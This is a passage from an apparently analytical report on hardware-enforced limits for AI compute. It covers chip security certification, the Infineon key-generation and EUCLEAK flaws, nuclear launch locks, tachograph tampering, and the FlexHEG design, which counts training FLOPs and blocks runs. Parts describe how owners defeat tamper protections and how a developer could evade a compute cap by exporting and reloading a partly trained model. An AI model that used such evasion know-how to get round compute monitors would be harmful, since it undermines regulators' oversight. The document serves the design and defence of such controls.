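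Six of the 26 points come from the secrecy of the design. If the maker or a thief published the design, the score would fall to 20 and the same chip would resist only basic attackers. Awarding these points makes sense because real attackers have to obtain the information, but a standard that let rival countries inspect each other's chips could not count on secrecy. Makers of open designs such as OpenTitan must earn the whole score from the physical and technical difficulty of the attack.

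Expertise may become a less reliable barrier too. In the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), officials describe new AI models with advanced abilities to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. If such a model could give a layman the skills this attack needs, the score would fall from 26 to 19. AI has less effect on the need for a laboratory, but not all laboratory equipment is expensive. ENISA counts anything up to €10,000 as standard equipment, which would include the device used in the Battering RAM attack on server memory. Only tools that cost more than €200,000, such as the best focused ion beams for cutting and rewiring chips, normally count as bespoke, the most expensive category.

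### When the attacker owns a data centre

The scale has no grade above high. Suppose several experts study a published design for two months, use 20 sample chips and a custom-built machine, and find an attack that one expert can repeat within a week on similar equipment. Under ENISA's tables, finding the attack scores 18 points and repeating it scores 14, for a total of 32. The laboratory could therefore know about the attack and still give the chip the top rating. The project would be expensive for a thief who wants to clone bank cards, but a company that has spent billions of dollars on accelerators could easily afford it.

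ENISA also treats some attacks as "not practical" and automatically rates them as high. For products made in large numbers, this includes attacks that take 2,000 or more samples to develop. A criminal would struggle to obtain that many secure chips unnoticed, but the owner of 100,000 accelerators already has enough samples. Time limits also depend on who the attacker is. In ENISA's example, a week-long attack on a lost card is useless because the issuer cancels the card's keys within days. That limit wouldn't constrain someone attacking their own accelerator, who has no reason to report it missing.

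The laboratory has much less time. ENISA expects testing at the highest level to take about three person-months for a new chip and one to three for software on a certified chip. A standard for AI chips could reuse this scoring method, but it would need a higher top grade and different assumptions about samples and time.

### Operating systems at the highest levels

A few operating system kernels have reached EAL6 or EAL7. In 2008 the US scheme certified INTEGRITY-178B, a kernel made by Green Hills Software for military aircraft and similar uses, at EAL6 with additions. The certificate covered only one version, running on one circuit board with a particular PowerPC processor. In France, Prove & Run obtained EAL7 for ProvenCore, a microkernel developed with formal proofs. A certification scheme can therefore assess proofs about an operating system, although ProvenCore, like seL4, is much smaller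 than Linux.

seL4's creators have estimated the cost of traditional high-assurance development at around $1,000 per line of code, and that of seL4 at around $400. They have an interest in the comparison, but even the higher figure would put a kernel of 10,000 lines at only $10 million. That is affordable for a component that every AI data centre could share.

The US government, once the main customer for such kernels, has since lost interest in high assurance levels. In 2011, its certification scheme withdrew the protection profile behind the INTEGRITY certificate. The scheme now mostly requires products to match an approved profile exactly, with tests specific to that kind of product and no additional assurance. This makes evaluations quicker and more consistent, but gives makers no official credit for proving more than the profile requires.

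### Modules that erase their keys

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for *cryptographic modules*, the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts data. Canada shares the validation programme. Where Common Criteria measures the attacker's effort, FIPS 140-3 mostly prescribes features at four levels:

- Level 1 requires approved algorithms and ordinary production-grade parts.
- Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, such as a seal that breaks when someone opens the case.
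- Level 3 requires a strong enclosure and, if it has a removable cover or door, circuits that erase unprotected keys when someone opens it.
- Level 4 requires the module to detect penetration from any direction and to withstand attempts to cause errors, for example with abnormal voltages or temperatures.

An examiner can check such features more easily than they can estimate an attacker's skill. But the list does not show how hard the features are to defeat, and an attacker may find a route the list does not cover.

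An early version of the standard required a formal model at Level 4. In 1998, IBM's 4758, a tamper-responding computer on a plug-in card, became the first product validated at that level. IBM's researchers wrote and checked their model with a theorem prover. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge used legitimate commands in IBM's banking software to extract secret keys from a 4758 without touching its defences. The software ran on the card but was outside the validation. FIPS 140-3 no longer requires a formal model. At Level 4, developers must state what must be true when each software component starts and what should be true when it finishes, but they don't have to prove that the code satisfies these statements.

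### Payment terminals and the card networks

Payment terminals are the closest mass-market equivalent to a chip that enforces rules in somebody else's building. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which the large card networks founded in 2006, sets the requirements for terminals that accept PINs. A terminal typically keeps its keys in memory powered by a small battery. Switches detect when someone opens the case, and a mesh of fine wires surrounds the sensitive parts. If someone trips a switch or cuts the mesh, the terminal erases the keys and stops working.

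The council adapted its attack scoring from Common Criteria but uses its own tables of points. In recent versions, defeating the tamper response to capture PINs must score at least 26 points, including at least 13 for repeating the attack. Extracting the keys that protect PINs must score at least 35, including at least 15 for repeating the attack. The minimum for repetition matters because an attack that is difficult to discover could otherwise be easy to repeat in thousands of shops.

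Each approval has an expiry date that depends on the version of the standard. The council published version 3 in 2010, and approvals under it expired in 2021. After that, shops can generally keep using terminals they have already installed, subject to the card networks' rules, but are not supposed to buy more of the expired model. This phases out old designs without forcing every shop to replace its equipment at once.

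The card networks impose these rules on banks by contract, and the banks impose them on shops, so no law is needed to enforce them. A shop with an unapproved terminal risks penalties, liability for fraud or losing the ability to accept cards. The arrangement works because a terminal is useless without the network. An AI chip can train a model with no connection to any such authority, so a standard for AI chips would need another form of leverage, such as a licence that the chip must renew to keep running.

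Some approved terminals have failed to keep attackers out. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge tapped the connection between card and terminal in two approved models that were common in Britain. For one model, they needed little more than a bent paper clip. The tap could record the PIN and enough card data to make a counterfeit magnetic stripe. The tamper response did not prevent this because it protected keys that the attack did not need. The researchers blamed a system in which makers choose and pay the laboratories that test their terminals, while banks and customers bear much of the loss. A standard could reduce the laboratories' incentive to be lenient by letting the regulator assign them or by holding them accountable for attacks they miss.

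### Two flaws in certified Infineon chips

The German company Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, passports and computers. In October 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published details of a flaw in the way many of these chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. An RSA public key contains the product N of two secret primes, p and q. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from N.

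A chip has to try many random numbers before it finds a prime. To save time, Infineon's software considered only numbers of the form

> p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is the product of the first few dozen primes, and k and a are random. No such number is divisible by any of the primes in M, so the chip wasted less time on hopeless candidates. But this also left far fewer possibilities. For 512-bit RSA keys, M is the product of the first 39 primes, and k and a together contain about 99 bits of randomness, in a prime that is 256 bits long.

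The pattern was visible from outside. Both primes leave a power of 65537 when divided by M, so their product does too:

> N mod M = 65537^(a + b) mod M

Here b plays the same role for the second prime as a does for p. Anyone could test a public key for this property in a fraction of a second. If the key had it, an attacker could guess a and use a known mathematical method to recover the rest of p. The researchers estimated that, on one processor core, this would take at most 97 days for a 1,024-bit key and about 140 years for a 2,048-bit key. They estimated that renting many machines to share the work for a 2,048-bit key would cost about $20,000 to $40,000.

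Infineon had used the flawed software since at least 2012. Affected products were certified under Common Criteria at EAL5+ and validated under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. The software was secret, and the researchers found the pattern by studying large numbers of keys the chips had produced. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. It could repair many of them remotely because the cards also supported a different kind of cryptography.

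In September 2024 the French security company NinjaLab disclosed another flaw in Infineon chips, which it called EUCLEAK. It affected ECDSA, a method of signing data. For each signature, the device chooses a secret number k and computes

> s = (h + r × d) / k

where h represents the message, r and s form the signature, and d is the private key. The arithmetic is modulo a large public number. Anyone who learns k for one signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

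> d = (s × k − h) / r

Infineon's software divided by the secret number k using a version of Euclid's algorithm whose running time depended on k. NinjaLab measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions and used them to find the key. The attacker had to open the device and measure it for a few minutes with equipment worth about €11,000. NinjaLab demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to accounts, but the same software ran in many other products. According to NinjaLab, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level of vulnerability analysis.

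This failure is more troubling than the weak keys, because such evaluations should find side channels. It also suggests that 80 evaluations of the same software provide far fewer than 80 independent chances to find a flaw. Laboratories reuse earlier results and share methods, and they may be less suspicious of a component that has passed many times.

A proof of functional correctness would have caught neither flaw. Infineon's software did produce primes, and it calculated the signatures correctly. Proofs could have helped only if the specification had required that every suitable prime be almost equally likely and that running time not depend on secrets. Both properties can be proved mathematically for software, so a standard could include them in the specification of any program that handles keys. A laboratory would still have to check the physical chip for leaks.

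### Certificates and patches

A certificate covers a particular version of a product. If the maker changes a line of code, the customer may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. When NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, for example, Infineon had already written a patch, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the patched software had not yet passed an evaluation. FIPS validations have had similar delays, and waits of more than a year led the US programme to introduce interim validations, which last two years instead of the usual five.

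Certification schemes allow products to change after they are certified. Common Criteria separates the initial evaluation from maintaining assurance afterwards, and makers can add requirements on how they handle flaws. Small changes may need only a review of their effects. The EU's certification scheme for Common Criteria products, EUCC, also lets a maker have its procedure for developing and installing patches evaluated in advance. The maker can then use that procedure to issue an urgent fix before the laboratory examines the new version. EUCC has been replacing Europe's national schemes since 2025.

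EUCC also requires makers to monitor vulnerabilities and report them to the certification body, which can suspend or withdraw a certificate. Certificates normally last at most five years, a limit the international Common Criteria agreement had already introduced in 2019. It is unclear how much the Infineon cases contributed to these changes, but expiry dates are sensible regardless, because a chip's true rating can fall while its certificate stays the same. Once an attack becomes well known, evaluators using ENISA's method stop awarding points for the time and expertise it took to invent.

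None of this helps if a device cannot accept a patch. YubiKeys do not allow firmware updates, so customers who wanted to remove the EUCLEAK flaw had to buy new ones. An updatable device avoids that expense, but its update mechanism needs the same scrutiny as OpenTitan's. AI agents repaired xv6's proofs within hours, so formal proofs could shorten the wait for some patches. The laboratory would then need to repeat only the tests that proofs cannot replace.

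### The tiers of the Cyber Resilience Act

All these schemes apply to particular markets or buyers, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It requires makers to assess risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates. Breaches of the main requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

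The act sorts products into four classes. In their draft requirements for chips, European standards bodies also grade attackers by capability, using the Common Criteria scale.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product | Attacker in the draft chip standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Most products | The maker | Not applicable |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, boot managers, processors with security functions | The maker, if it fully applies a recognised standard; otherwise an outside body | No claim, or a survey of known flaws |
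| Important, class II | Hypervisors, firewalls, tamper-resistant processors | An outside body | Basic to enhanced-basic |
| Critical | Smart cards, secure elements, hardware security boxes | An outside body, or EU certification if the Commission makes it compulsory | Moderate or high, for smart cards and secure elements |

In classes I and II, makers of free and open-source software can assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation. Anyone can then examine the evidence, but it's possible that nobody will. This rule could cover a kernel like seL4, so the act might require less outside scrutiny of an open hypervisor than of a proprietary one.

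The act's rules for outside assessment bodies have applied since 11 June 2026, and makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September. The main product requirements apply from 11 December 2027, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* sets out. At the European Commission's June meeting, experts warned that makers could compete for assessors. EU countries are supposed to have enough assessors by the end of 2026.

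### Unfinished standards and the absence of proof

The act states what makers must achieve but leaves most technical detail to *harmonised standards*. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission had cited none by 11 November 2026, according to *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026), an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. If it still has cited none by December 2027, makers of operating systems will need an outside assessor unless they can use another recognised route, such as EU certification.

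The European standards organisation ETSI has written 17 of the drafts, including those for operating systems and hypervisors. Public comment on the hypervisor draft closed in September and on the operating-system draft in October, and all 17 now await a formal vote. The original deadline for product standards was 30 October 2026, according to the CRA Guide. In July, cyberresilienceact.eu (2026) reported that the Commission had drafted a two-month postponement.

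Another body, CENELEC, is responsible for the chip standards. Its *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026) completed its public enquiry in April, and CENELEC forecasts publication in February 2027. The draft covers secure start-up, updates, isolation, erasure of data and tamper response. Despite the title, it is for environments where the attack potential is "low but non-negligeable". The stronger grades are in another CENELEC draft, *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), which covers smart cards and secure elements.

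An April draft of ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026) describes 16 uses, from a system for learning and research to a data-centre server that hosts many untrusted users, and assigns a set of protections to each instead of using a single scale of levels. This is closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's "risk-commensurate specifications" than aviation's levels are, because the required behaviour changes as well as the evidence. The 21 headings for technical requirements include memory safety, secure updates and access control, but none is for formal specification or proof.

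The act does not require formal proof for any class. Even the draft for smart cards and secure elements builds on protection profiles that typically require EAL4 with stronger attack tests (EAL4+), and EAL4 does not include a formal model. A maker could choose EAL6 or EAL7, but its assessment under the act would be no lighter than a competitor's at EAL4+.

The classes also depend on a product's main function, not on how much harm its computing power could do. A data-centre accelerator might count as a processor with security functions if those functions protect other products. Otherwise it might fall into the default class, where only its maker assesses it. In that case, the security chip in a bank card would face a much stricter examination than the accelerator.

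## Nuclear weapon locks and tachographs: devices that refuse their own operators

A payment terminal stores secrets that the shop that owns it isn't meant to access, but most shopkeepers have no reason to attack it. If a chip blocked non-compliant code, some owners would badly want to run that code. Two existing technologies face similar pressure. Permissive action links are locks that stop soldiers from using the nuclear weapons in their charge without a code from higher command. Digital tachographs record the working hours of lorry drivers in the European Union, where drivers and their employers can earn more by breaking the limits. The nuclear lock prevents unauthorised use, while the tachograph records violations without stopping the lorry.

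### The 1962 decision to lock nuclear weapons

By the early 1960s the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe. Some were on German and Turkish aircraft, with a lone American sentry to stop the pilot from taking off without permission. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy halted further deliveries until plans for locks were under way. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally ill soldier might try to fire one.

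On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of US forces. The order survives in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), together with a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for US control.
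3. Stop US or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make the weapons useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized them.

Most of these would now be called threat models. Wiesner expected the available locks to give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops. Protection against seizure would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock, and such weapons needed more research. He estimated that equipping every weapon in the European theatre would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

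Wiesner thought the locks were simple enough that building them quickly would not make the weapons less reliable, but a weapon would still be useless if its code did not arrive. Headquarters could solve that problem by releasing the code to the American custodian beside the weapon. This would make the weapon as ready to use as it had been before the lock was fitted. The lock would then give no protection against that custodian, so its strength depended on who held the code as well as on the device.

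### How the locks work

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, defines a permissive action link as a device that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters a prescribed code. The early electrical versions used four-digit codes, according to a table on the Nuclear Weapon Archive website. A thief who could try one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 combinations in about 28 hours. Later versions lock up after a limited number of wrong attempts. If a six-digit lock allowed five attempts, a thief guessing at random would have a 5 in 1,000,000 chance of opening it.

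A capable thief would try to bypass the lock, so designers buried it deep inside the weapon and added tamper response. On some weapons, an *active protection system* detects attempts to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys those components. Some also have a *command disablement system*, which lets a soldier make the warhead inoperable without an explosion. According to published accounts from the 1980s, even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory could not set off a modern locked weapon without the code. Outsiders cannot test this claim because the designs are secret.

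The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) has the more modest aim of "prevent[ing] or delay[ing]" unauthorised use. Delay is valuable because armed forces will try to recapture a stolen weapon. At least two screened and qualified people must also be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong action by the other. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, missile crews on duty can send a code to inhibit an erroneous launch by another crew. An accelerator in its owner's building would have none of these protections, so its lock would have to hold out for much longer.

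### Always and never

People who work on US nuclear weapons speak of the *always/never rule*: a weapon must always work when the president authorises its use and never detonate otherwise. The two demands conflict because each extra lock that could prevent an unauthorised detonation could also fail in war and block an authorised one.

Suppose a lock wrongly opens with probability q and wrongly stays shut with probability r. If a weapon has two independent locks and both must open, the probabilities become

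> both wrongly open: q²
>
> at least one wrongly stays shut: 1 − (1 − r)², or about 2r when r is small

If q and r are both 1 in 1,000, the second lock cuts the chance of a wrongful opening to 1 in a million but raises the chance of a wrongful refusal to about 1 in 500.

Weapon designers ease the conflict for accidents by requiring reliability only in *normal environments*, the conditions they expect in storage, transport and wartime use. In *abnormal environments*, such as a plane crash or a fire, the weapon must be safe but may stop working. Before anyone sends the signals that enable and arm the weapon, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal environments, or 1 in a million per accident.

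Engineers meet the accident limit with strong links and weak links. They enclose the components needed for detonation in a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. A *strong link* is a gate in this barrier, built to withstand severe shock, heat and voltage. It opens only for a particular pattern of long and short pulses that lightning or a damaged wire is extremely unlikely to produce. A *weak link* is a component that is essential for detonation but fails under relatively mild stress. In a fire, the weak link fails first, so even if the strong link and the barrier fail later, the energy they let through can no longer cause a nuclear detonation.

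Modern weapons have two strong links with different patterns, one for human intent and one for the expected flight path. If each fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents and their failures are independent, the pair can meet the limit of 1 in a million. Designers also try to place weak links beside the strong links, so that both are exposed to the same heat or impact.

A compliance chip could follow the same principle by making its computing circuits fail before its proof checker does. If an owner lowered the voltage to cause errors, for example, the chip would stop computing before the checker began to accept bad proofs. But an owner, unlike a fire, could search for the one combination of heat and voltage that defeats the strong link and spares the weak one. Strong links protect against accidents, and their pulse patterns need not be secret. Weapons also need permissive action links because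 a thief could learn such a pattern.

### The eight-zeros dispute

Tegmark and Omohundro mention, as an example of poor security, that for 15 years the code guarding US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. The claim comes from Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. He wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Strategic Air Command had set the locks to zeros because it worried more about delays to a wartime launch than about an unauthorised one. The crews' checklist included making sure that nobody had accidentally dialled another digit. Robert McNamara, who had been defense secretary when the force grew to 1,000 missiles, believed the locks were working. When Blair told him otherwise, he said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

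The military told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) responded by quoting the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 manual, the code switches are normally set to 00000000, and Blair reports that its launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. The March 1978 manual adds a step in which the crew inserts an unlock code. The command's official history for 1977 describes a change made between the two manuals, which removed the enabling code from the launch centres and installed panels that needed a code sent with the launch order.

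This evidence supports Blair on the point that matters for security, that before 1977 the crews already had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, whatever one calls the zeros. The figure of 15 years is less certain. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for these missiles until after a feasibility report, so the first missiles may have had no such lock.

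The story is also weak evidence about the weapons in Europe. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, points out that the Minuteman lock controlled the launch system, whereas a permissive action link is inside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier. He argues that the purpose of permissive action links was to deal with the capture of weapons and had nothing to do with American launch crews.

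Blair had pressed the Air Force since 1974 to activate the locks to guard against terrorists, and Bellovin credits an article Blair co-wrote in 1977 with prompting the change. Another reason, according to the official history, was that the command wanted to save money by having fewer crews serve more often, and so planned to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. The new lock compensated for the resulting weakness in the two-person rule. The army in Europe also benefited from its locks, which let it keep weapons near the front line without fear that an advancing enemy would capture usable bombs. Operators were more willing to accept a control when it allowed them to do something they wanted.

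The Minuteman case shows that even a sound lock that examiners have approved can give no protection if the operator chooses how to set it. Under a chip standard, someone other than the operator should therefore choose any secret the rule depends on. Inspectors should also check the settings of installed devices, in person or by attestation, rather than assume, as McNamara did, that installation is enough.

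### How a digital tachograph works

EU law normally limits a lorry driver to nine hours at the wheel each day, with a break of 45 minutes after four and a half hours. Older tachographs drew a trace on a paper disc. New lorries have had to carry a digital version since 2006, and it has three main parts:

- The *vehicle unit*, a recorder in the cab, stores speed, distance, driving time and faults.
- The *motion sensor*, usually on the gearbox, tells the vehicle unit when the lorry is moving.
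- The *driver card*, a personal smart card, stores the driver's own record, so that it follows the driver from one lorry to another.

The motion sensor sends electrical pulses to the vehicle unit as the gearbox turns. It also counts the pulses, and the vehicle unit can request this count in encrypted form and compare it with the pulses it has received. Feeding false pulses into the cable therefore creates a mismatch. A technician has to pair each sensor with its vehicle unit using a workshop card. The vehicle unit and the workshop card each hold half of the key that protects the sensor's secrets, so a lorry owner who has only the vehicle unit cannot pair it with a fake sensor.

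Laboratories evaluate the vehicle units, sensors and cards under Common Criteria before the authorities approve them. Seals on the sensor and other connections show whether someone has opened them. An approved workshop must inspect and calibrate the whole installation at least every two years. The police or transport inspectors can read the records at the roadside or at the company's offices.

### Tampering and redesign

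Drivers and hauliers have tampered with nearly every part of the tachograph system. Some used magnets to stop the sensor from detecting motion, so the vehicle unit recorded a rest while the lorry was moving. Others added electronics to the sensor connection, used altered software in the vehicle unit, or drove with somebody else's card. Some workshops helped them. Encryption did not prevent the tampering with magnets, because the sensor correctly encrypted a false count. A chip that signed reports about its own use would have the same weakness if its owner could make the circuit that measured that use give false readings.

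The EU has responded with several redesigns. From 2012, new equipment had to check the motion sensor's data against a second, independent source and resist or detect magnetic interference. The *smart tachograph*, which new lorries have carried since June 2019, records the vehicle's position by satellite. Its short-range radio lets inspectors check passing lorries for signs of tampering and decide which to stop. A second version followed in 2023. EU Reporter's *Stronger and more unified enforcement of EU rules in international road transport* lists automatic recording of border crossings, better resistance to tampering and easier software updates among that version's changes.

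The EU set deadlines for replacing older tachographs instead of waiting for them to wear out. According to *Smart tachograph 2*, from Ireland's Road Safety Authority, vehicles that work internationally had to replace analogue or early digital tachographs by the end of 2024, and the first version of the smart tachograph by 18 August 2025. A lorry registered just before the second version became compulsory therefore needed a new tachograph after two years. Vans over 2.5 tonnes that carry goods internationally came under the rules in July 2026. In *Smart tachograph 2 (LCVs)*, the Road Safety Authority warned their owners of long waits at approved workshops if too many booked late.

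National approval authorities must tell the European Commission when a software vulnerability in a tachograph's vehicle unit, motion sensor or card requires action. *Mandatory security software updates*, a page from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, then lists the affected models, the replacement software and the installation deadline. It includes compulsory updates for 2026, two decades after digital tachographs became mandatory. A chip standard would need similar powers to order updates and retire hardware, though replacing an accelerator costs far more than replacing a tachograph.

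### What the enforcement figures show

According to the European Commission, EU countries reported about 3.03 million offences against the rules on drivers' hours and tachographs in 2021 and 2022, up from 2.25 million in the previous report. Of the vehicles inspectors checked at the roadside, 83% had digital tachographs. Roadside checks accounted for 53% of the working days inspectors examined, and checks at companies' premises accounted for 47%.

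The total includes every kind of offence, not just tampering. Almost half of the offences found at the roadside concerned driving times, breaks and rest periods, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024). These offences are partly a sign that the tachograph works, because many drivers who broke the limits left a usable record. Successful manipulation isn't counted because it goes undetected. The Commission judged that compliance had improved even though the number of offences rose by 35%, so the total by itself is a poor measure of how well the system works.

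Inspectors cannot check every journey, but they don't need to, because one overtired driver, though dangerous, can do only limited harm. European Union rules require countries to give transport firms a risk rating, which helps inspectors concentrate on firms with bad records. A fine for one detected offence can then deter many others.

### Which case an accelerator resembles

| Condition | Nuclear weapon lock | Digital tachograph | Closest match for a data-centre accelerator |
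|---|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | Thousands | Millions | Tachograph |
| Custody | Armed forces under orders | The haulier who profits from the lorry | Tachograph |
| Motive to cheat | Rare among crews, but commanders fear delay | Regular extra income | Tachograph, with far more money at stake |
| Inspection | Constant guard and the two-person rule | Workshop visits and sample checks | Tachograph at present, but closer inspection is possible |
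| Cost of wrongful refusal | A weapon may fail in war | Low, because the lorry can keep driving | Between the two |

The accelerator resembles the tachograph in most respects, which is discouraging because hauliers have cheated throughout the tachograph's history. But a driver gains from manipulating one device, whereas a company training a forbidden frontier model would have to defeat thousands of chips. It would need a method that staff could repeat cheaply, and more people would know about the cheating. The chips would also be in large buildings that use a lot of power, which inspectors can find more easily than a particular lorry. Inspectors could visit often, or even stay on site.

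The harm from one missed violation could be much closer to the nuclear case than to the tachograph case. If Tegmark and Omohundro are right about the dangers of AGI, a regulator could not accept a system that catches most offenders and fines them afterwards. The chip would have to prevent the violation even when its owner, like a tachograph's owner, has a motive to defeat it. Neither precedent shows that a device can do this, because nuclear locks have armed guards around them and tachographs only have to make cheating risky.

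### The cost of wrongful refusal

A tachograph mostly avoids the problem of wrongful refusal because it does not control the engine. If it breaks, the driver can continue with handwritten records until a workshop repairs it, and a driver who loses a card can work without one for up to 15 days. Cheats can abuse these exceptions, but without them a faulty card could strand a load of food or medicine.

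An accelerator that refuses to run has a direct cost, which large training runs multiply because their chips depend on one another. Suppose each chip wrongly refuses once in ten years, or 87,600 hours, and a run uses 100,000 chips. If the refusals are independent and any one of them interrupts the run, the average time between interruptions is

> 87,600 hours ÷ 100,000 = 0.876 hours, or about 53 minutes

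To reduce this to one interruption a month, each chip could wrongly refuse only once in 73 million hours, or about 8,300 years. That is stricter than aviation's limit for hazardous failures. Unlike an aircraft maker, a chip maker could test directly whether its product meets the limit. By the rule that Ladkin and Littlewood give for software, 95% confidence requires about 219 million hours without a wrongful refusal, which 100,000 chips would complete in three months.

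Such a test would measure random faults but could miss a fault that affects every chip at once. A faulty update to the proof checker might make a whole fleet reject valid programs, and an expired licence could do the same in a system that requires remote renewal. If hospitals or power companies relied on those chips, the harm would go well beyond the owner's lost income.

The severity of the response also matters. A refusal that ends when someone supplies a valid proof stops work for minutes or hours. If each wrongful refusal permanently disabled the chip, much as tamper response can disable a nuclear weapon until it returns to the factory, the owner of 100,000 chips would lose about 10,000 a year at the rate in the first example. At $30,000 a chip, that would cost $300 million a year. Most owners would not tolerate such losses and would press for an override. But an override that the owner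 controlled would be as weak as a code of eight zeros, and one that only a regulator could use would require staff who could respond within minutes, day and night.

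## FlexHEG: a design for AI chips that check rules

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a design for AI chips that would observe what they are computing, refuse forbidden work, and resist owners who try to disable these checks. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a *guarantee processor* to each accelerator or group of accelerators to monitor or control the data going in and out. A *secure enclosure* around both would detect tampering and respond to it. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work, which is mainly about rival states that want to check each other's use of AI chips without giving away their models' secrets.

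David Dalrymple, one of the authors, originally imagined something closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. Every device would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules on its own, with no software bugs and no way to tamper with it, so no authority would need to know who owned it. While writing the report, the authors concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip cannot observe its user's intentions, and many safety properties cannot yet be defined precisely enough for a chip to check. They also thought nobody could justify trusting a device that much before it had been widely used. Their broader version of FlexHEG therefore includes chips that only produce signed evidence for an inspector, as well as chips that block rule violations.

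### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than the accelerator, which makes it easier to examine. Its maker could also publish the design without revealing the accelerator maker's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour placing the processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, which they call an *interlock*. A processor beside this path could read the accelerator's memory, but the owner might give it false readings. An interlock can block data as well as observe it, and it depends less on the accelerator's own reports.

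Outside developers would probably find it easiest to build the interlock into the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between virtual machines. But in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, the accelerators exchange data over separate, faster links, so an interlock in the network card would monitor traffic between racks but not within them. Inspectors would have to treat the whole rack as one unit, or the designers would have to add interlocks to the internal links.

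The chip's purpose determines how strong the enclosure must be. If inspectors only want evidence of past use, seals and cameras that reveal tampering may be enough. A chip that must obey a rule in future also has to stop working permanently before an attacker can remove the rule. Petrie and Aarne suggest a conductive mesh and a battery, as in payment terminals, with extra sensors for threats such as lasers and sudden temperature changes. After an intrusion, charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the accelerator. They would suit existing accelerators because they need no change to the main chip. A more experimental option is a layer of nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

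Cooling complicates all of this. An accelerator can give off 1,200 watts, so the enclosure must let heat out without letting tools in.

### One training run, step by step

Suppose a rule stops any training run at 10^26 FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training). Petrie and Aarne describe how to connect the accelerators and how to count their FLOPs as separate procedures, which would fit together like this:

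1. The developer restarts every accelerator, which erases any data left in its memory. Each interlock creates a new session number and sets its FLOP count to zero.
2. The developer declares which accelerators will send data to which. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its accelerator's partners in a local table, or requests them from an outside authority, which can refuse.
3. Each guarantee processor creates a key to encrypt outgoing data and sends it to the approved partners. Accelerators outside the group cannot read the data.
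4. The developer loads the training data through the interlocks, which record its size and its hash, a short digital fingerprint.
5. Each interlock counts the FLOPs its accelerator performs. Before it sends a result to another accelerator, it attaches a list of counts, one for every accelerator that contributed. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own list and keeps the higher number where both lists have one.
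6. If the total stays below 10^26, the run continues, and the guarantee processor signs a certificate for the finished model. If the total reaches the limit, the interlock stops the run.

Keeping a separate count for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOPs and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each kept a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, both lists show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. A list for a million accelerators would take only about 30 megabytes.

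A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping just short of it, exporting the half-trained model, and loading it into a new run disguised as training data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect the data and confirm its hash. Alternatively, the interlock could reject any large file until three months after somebody had recorded its hash, for example on a public blockchain. A run of 10^27 FLOPs would then need ten stages with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.)

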